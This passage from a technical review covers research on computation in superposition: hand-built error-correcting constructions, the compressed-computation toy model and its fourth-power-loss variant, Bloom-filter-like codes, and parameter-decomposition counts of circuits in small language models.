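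The theory failed because noise switched on neurons that should have been off. These neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons, a runaway process the researchers call a seizure. The seizure started in the on-indicators of idle circuits. With six copies, overlap with one active circuit can raise an idle on-indicator to at most 1/6, below the threshold of 0.25, but overlap with two can raise it to 1/3. Each network neuron also serves about 13 circuits, so errors too small to matter individually can add up and switch it on.

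The test answers Apollo Research's question about real numbers by showing that circuits can compute with real values in superposition, though these values are harder to protect from noise than boolean ones. An on-indicator has only two correct values, so the network can round it. A rotated vector can point in any direction, so rounding it would destroy information unless the task allowed only certain angles. The error-correction layers that make deep boolean circuits possible therefore don't carry over directly.

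### When sharing neurons starts to pay

In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers said that the framework works when Td²/D² is below 0.004, but that this allows little superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. The rotations network was at about 0.009. Reducing that to 0.004 would mean cutting the number of circuits from 557 to 250, exactly the number that would fit if each circuit had its own neurons.

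By the same figure, a layer can hold 0.004(D/d)² circuits if they share neurons and D/d if they don't, so sharing fits more circuits only when D/d exceeds 250. A layer of 4,096 neurons with circuits of width 16 could hold 262 circuits instead of 256. With 10,000 neurons and circuits of width 4, it could hold 25,000 instead of 2,500. This extrapolates from one rule of thumb for small networks, and the true threshold probably depends on the number of active circuits, the depth and the type of circuit. But it shows that the constants hidden in the capacity formula can determine whether sharing neurons helps.

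Better designs could lower the threshold. In the rotations task, the same circuits stay active throughout, so the network could store the on-indicators once and copy them from layer to layer. The researchers chose not to do this so they could test a general method. In a real network, earlier results probably help determine which circuits later layers use.

### An exact construction for one active circuit

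Noise is avoidable if only one circuit is ever active. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) describes a network that runs any one of exactly D²/d² circuits without error.

The construction divides D neurons into D/d blocks of d neurons and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks, i and j. The input starts in block i. The weights from block i to block j are those of the circuit's first layer, so block j computes that layer's output. The weights from block j back to block i then apply the second layer, and the data keep moving between the two blocks until the circuit is finished. At each step, a large negative bias switches off every block except the one that should receive the data.

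The number of circuits comes from the (D/d)² ordered pairs of blocks. Many circuits share each block, but each circuit has its own weights between blocks. Tracking i and j takes D/d + ⌈log₂(D/d)⌉ extra neurons, and loading the input and unloading the output take two extra layers.

Gibson tested an earlier version with 16,384 circuits of width 8 in a network of 1,280 neurons, although each circuit had only one layer. The final design would need 1,159 neurons, enough for only 144 circuits if each had its own neurons. The number of circuits this design can hold comes close to the limit set by the number of parameters. For ten-layer circuits of this width in a very wide network, the limit is only about 35% higher than that number.

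Gibson prefers exact constructions because neural networks can greatly amplify small errors, which makes the constants in noisy constructions large and hard to calculate. However, Gibson's exact construction solves a much easier task, in which the input specifies which circuit to run. The method doesn't directly extend to several active circuits.

The way this task counts parameters also has a loophole. A commenter on *Ping pong computation in superposition* noted that the weights that feed the input into the network don't count toward its size. Those weights could encode the chosen circuit, and the network could be a general-purpose simulator that runs whatever circuit they encode. The number of circuits would then no longer measure how much the network itself can hold. Gibson agreed that this was a good argument against the setup. Considering only circuits that are very deep relative to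 the network's width would make the trick harder, but Gibson called this a hacky fix.

### Hand-coding a lookup table

In July 2026, members of the group behind the rotations test studied a shallower task, in which a one-layer network memorises a random label for each of many pairs of tokens. The number of pairs that trained networks could memorise grew roughly in proportion to their number of parameters, as expected from the counting argument. Hand-coded networks scaled almost as well when they needed only 90% accuracy, but they memorised about a tenth as many pairs. Without training the network, AI agents have since found weights that perform about as well as the trained ones.

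## What trained networks do

The constructions so far prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The most closely studied test is a toy network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs, which appears in three papers that Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote. The first presented the network as an apparent case of computation in superposition. The second argued that it probably wasn't one. The third changed the training, and the resulting network probably does compute in superposition.

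### The compressed computation model

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues built the model in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) to test their proposed parameter decomposition method. Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, and the network has to compute the ReLU of every input. The obvious solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the rest. When an input is nonzero, ignoring it produces an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083.

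The trained network's error was lower than that. Braun and colleagues took this as a sign that the network computed more functions than it had neurons. They called the effect "compressed computation" and left open whether it differed from computation in superposition.

Before the inputs reached the neurons, a fixed random matrix placed them along 100 nearly perpendicular directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carried a copy of the inputs past the neurons and added it to the output. The target was x + ReLU(x), so the copy was supposed to supply x and the neurons ReLU(x).

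Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low error to this copy. Because the directions overlap slightly, the copy of each input contains a little of every other input. The neurons have to correct for this, so their real target is

y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the mixing matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

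This let them train a plain one-layer network and choose M themselves. With M = 0, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that ignores half of them. With a random M, the advantage returned, and it grew as the typical size of M's entries increased to about 0.03. When they took a network trained with a random M and continued its training with M = 0, it went straight back to the 0.083 level, so the mixing did more than help training reach a good solution.

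The explanation has gaps. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs without error bars, and a solution built by hand from M reproduced only part of the advantage. But a network that computed 100 ReLUs in superposition should have kept its advantage at M = 0.

### Why squared error favours half the features

Training on squared error leads the network to compute 50 of the 100 features and ignore the rest. Inputs with one active feature, which has a positive value, show why. The network's response to each feature can be written as a column of a 100 × 100 table, scaled so that the ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every column is a weighted sum of the output weights of the same 50 neurons, so the table has rank at most 50. Any such table has a total squared error of at least 50, which is also the error from computing 50 features perfectly and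 ignoring the other 50. Sharing neurons can at best match that error on these inputs, and it adds interference when several features are active.

The same argument may also explain why mixing helped. Adding M to the ideal table stretches it along some directions and shrinks it along others. A network can bring the total error on these inputs below 50 by using its 50 neurons for the stretched directions. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50-dimensional subspace that M stretches.

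The result changes if training penalises the fourth power of the error, because large errors then count much more relative to small ones. Suppose each feature, when active, comes out at half strength and the other 99 outputs are each wrong by about 0.05. The squared errors sum to about 0.5, the same as the average when the network ignores half the features. The fourth powers sum to only 0.063, while the average for ignoring half the features is still 0.5.

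Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and compared training on squared error with training on the fourth power of the error. The network still handled half the features and ignored the rest when trained on squared error, but it handled all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by the mean error, fell from 0.999 to 0.031. Every other exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had a similar effect.

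The rank argument also applies to this network, so on inputs with one positive feature its total squared error can't be lower than that of the obvious solution. The network makes many small errors instead of large ones, which is closer to the standard in the boolean proofs, where the largest error on any input is limited.

### A code with six neurons per feature

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out most of the mechanism. The input weights fall into two separate groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to a set of five to seven of the 50 neurons, and they call this set the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. When a feature is active, its codeword neurons switch on, and the small negative weights keep the other neurons at zero.

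The output weights closely match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them. With these weights, the network reads each feature mainly from the neurons in its codeword, because codewords overlap little.

Researchers tested whether codewords identify features by taking the activations one feature produced and placing them on the codeword neurons of another. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the largest output was then the one for the second feature. The choice of neurons therefore determines which feature's output is largest.

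The network also outputs active features at about 81% of their true value. Because features share neurons, an active feature causes errors in the outputs of inactive ones. Scaling all the outputs down reduces these errors but adds a small error to the active feature's output.

Given the codewords, three numbers describe the network fairly well: one value for the large input weights, one for the small ones, and a scale for the output weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also built networks from codes they designed themselves.

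| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained with the fourth power of the error | 1.00 |
| Designed code: five neurons per feature, overlaps minimised | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords with three fitted numbers | 1.13 |
| Half the features, plus a constant offset for the rest | 26 |
| Half the features | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

The designed code does as well as the trained one, so the particular codewords hardly matter as long as their overlaps are small. Designed codes made without the step that reduces overlaps had losses of 1.7 to 1.9.

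The remaining 13% comes from details that are only partly understood. The large input weights vary, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But the best weights vary almost as much in designed codes where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. The output weights also differ slightly from a pseudoinverse, for unknown reasons.

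Training produced the same kind of code when the 1,000-dimensional embedding was restored, so the solution doesn't depend on the simplified inputs. A network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its error evenly, although the researchers did not check its mechanism. The code resembles the random sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues, but the task uses real numbers and only one layer. It is not yet known whether such codes still work in deeper networks, where noise builds up.

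### Other small networks

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) found a similar code in a network trained on a different task. The input is a weighted mixture of a few tokens from a large vocabulary, and the network has to give those tokens equal probability and the rest almost none. Training assigned each token its own set of neurons. The hidden layer flattens the differences in weight, so that each neuron is roughly on if any token in the input uses it and off otherwise. A token gets a high probability if all its neurons are on.

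A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set, works the same way. It never rejects a member, but it sometimes accepts a non-member whose positions all happen to be on. The trained network produced the same kind of error, splitting the probability almost equally between the true tokens and the false one.

Gibson's task allows rare failures, whereas an ε-linear representation has to be accurate on every input. Allowing rare failures reduces the number of neurons needed, because the chance of a false positive in a Bloom filter falls exponentially with its width. Gibson's explanation doesn't account for how evenly the network spreads the probability.

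Training on U-AND gives a very different circuit. The network in *Compressed Computation* had 1,000 neurons and 100 features, three of them active. Its input weights took two values, about 0.1 and −0.25, and every neuron contributed to every output. The output layer read each AND in essentially the way Hänni and colleagues did for random layers, and a frozen random first layer gave similar readouts in this experiment. Training spread every AND over the whole layer even when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own.

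The circuit constructions predict that each circuit should use few neurons when a layer's inputs are noisy. This network received exact inputs, so its dense circuits don't contradict that prediction. When inputs are exact and very sparse, averaging over many neurons reduces the error more than it adds interference. The training also penalised large weights, which favours spreading a computation over more neurons. Linda Linsefors, who developed the corrected construction with Bushnaq, has reported a preliminary finding that adding noise to the inputs makes trained circuits use few neurons. If this holds up, the dense circuits may be specific to single layers with clean inputs.

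Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained two-layer networks on formulas made of pairwise ANDs. According to Shi and colleagues, the signs of the learned weights showed output channels, the shared sets of neurons that Adler and Shavit had used in their proofs. Red Hat's *How neural networks might actually think* (2025) compares this approach to reading a circuit's wiring diagram instead of measuring its voltages.

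A small network can also solve a task without superposition, even when the task seems to need it. In one experiment, a network with six neurons had to recognise the names of eight famous athletes and reject mismatched first and last names. Some neurons responded to several athletes and signalled a match, as the network's designers had expected all of them to do. Others worked in pairs to signal a mismatch. For these neurons, each first name adds a number and the matching last name subtracts it, so matching names cancel out. Mismatched names leave a remainder, which switches on one of the two neurons.

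Two neurons can memorise any number of pairs this way, as long as no name appears in more than one pair. Their output doesn't identify the athlete, so a later layer couldn't use it to look up the person's sport. The number of facts per neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition unless we also know what the task requires.

### Counting the parts of a language model

Nobody knows in advance which functions a language model computes. Parameter decomposition is one way to estimate how many there are. Current methods split each weight matrix into rank-1 parts, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes along another. A matrix can be split into more parts than it has dimensions, so these methods can in principle find circuits in superposition.

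In December 2025, alongside the rotations test, Bushnaq described very early results from decomposing models such as GPT-2 Small. These models rarely seemed to have more rank-1 parts than neurons in a layer, let alone the square of that number. Bushnaq expected much wider models to have more circuits relative to their neurons, but doubted that any real model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

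This leaves open how language models remember so many facts. One explanation, proposed with the rotations test, is that many facts share a lookup. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a model could use the same neurons for every phrase completed by that word. Lookups may also need only a layer or two, which would give errors fewer layers in which to build up.

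Random facts have less structure to reuse, but trained networks can still store many of them. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes how to construct layers that store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F. Trained layers stored 6 to 10 times as many facts as the constructed ones. If language models contain few circuits, the reason may be that language has so much structure to reuse.

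The newest decomposition gives a more careful count than Bushnaq's early remark. The first decomposition method took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method that needs less compute, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

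The method trains a second network to predict which parts the model needs at each position in a text. Removing the other parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the model's output. To enforce this, training searches for the removals that change the output most.

| Layer | Parts in use anywhere | Parts needed at an average position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 45 |
| Second | 848 | 19 |
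| Third | 1,943 | 50 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92 |

Each layer has 3,072 neurons, so two layers have more parts than neurons. But the parts come from six matrices per layer, four of which belong to attention and don't connect to the neurons. In the second layer, 386 of the 848 parts are in attention, which leaves 462 for the two matrices that connect to the neurons. That layer may be unrepresentative, since the researchers suspect that its decomposition went wrong. Overall, the model has about one part for every 2,800 weights in the matrices, far fewer than one circuit per weight.

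The number of parts the method used also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available varied from half to four times the original. Transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation and are related to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), instead used more directions almost in proportion to the number available.

### How the method shapes the count

A stable count can still be wrong, because it depends on the method's rules for what counts as a part. For example, Gibson's exact construction can fit 64 rank-1 circuits into layers of 21 neurons, in groups of eight that start from or lead to the same neurons. The weights of each group add up to a single rank-1 matrix, so a method that only minimised the number of parts needed at once would count each group as one part and report eight parts instead of 64.

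The researchers therefore added a penalty on parts that the model uses often, so that the method tends to split them. They chose the penalty's form largely by trial and error, and report that setting it too low produces fewer parts, each with several unrelated roles. They also saw signs that some parts still combined two unrelated computations.

The search for damaging combinations can cause the opposite problem, where the method counts idle circuits as necessary. In a network that computes in superposition, the noise from idle circuits mostly cancels. An unrestricted search could remove every idle circuit whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive, so the remaining noise would add up and change the output. To limit this, the researchers apply one combination to a whole batch of texts in the final test. They say they don't know how strict the search should be.

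Rare circuits may be missing. A part counts as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million, so a lookup that the model uses once in ten million words would not appear. The parts also leave out some of what the model does. With only the parts marked as necessary, the model performs about as well as it did after 12% of its training. Circuits that store memorised facts could be a large share of what is missing, and they are the most relevant to the dispute over how many circuits there are.

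Counting parts can overstate the number of circuits, because a circuit with several steps needs parts in several matrices. A shared lookup for "Paris" would count as one part or a few, however many facts depend on it.

Other methods divide the same weights differently. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a weight matrix can generally be decomposed in many ways and that the weights alone don't determine which is right. Their method ties each part to a feature in the activations. They gave every matrix in GPT-2 Small 6,144 parts, twice the number of neurons in a layer. They chose this number in advance, so it isn't evidence of how many circuits the model has.

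Cao and colleagues also tested the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on single matrices from larger models. A judge had to pick which of five text excerpts did not activate the same part as the other four, a task where guessing gives 20% accuracy. The judge scored 20% on a model with two billion parameters and 22% on one with eight billion, compared with 62% and 57% for Cao and colleagues' own method. They were testing a competing method, on only one matrix per model, but the results are a reason not to assume that counts from a small model carry over to larger ones.

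The low counts are therefore evidence that a small language model can do most of its computation with few parts at a time, and that those parts are far fewer than its weights. They don't set an upper limit on the number of circuits. A better test would use a network whose functions are already known, and the compressed computation model can now be that network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to run parameter decomposition on their version, which has 100 known functions and 50 neurons, to see whether the method recovers the functions.
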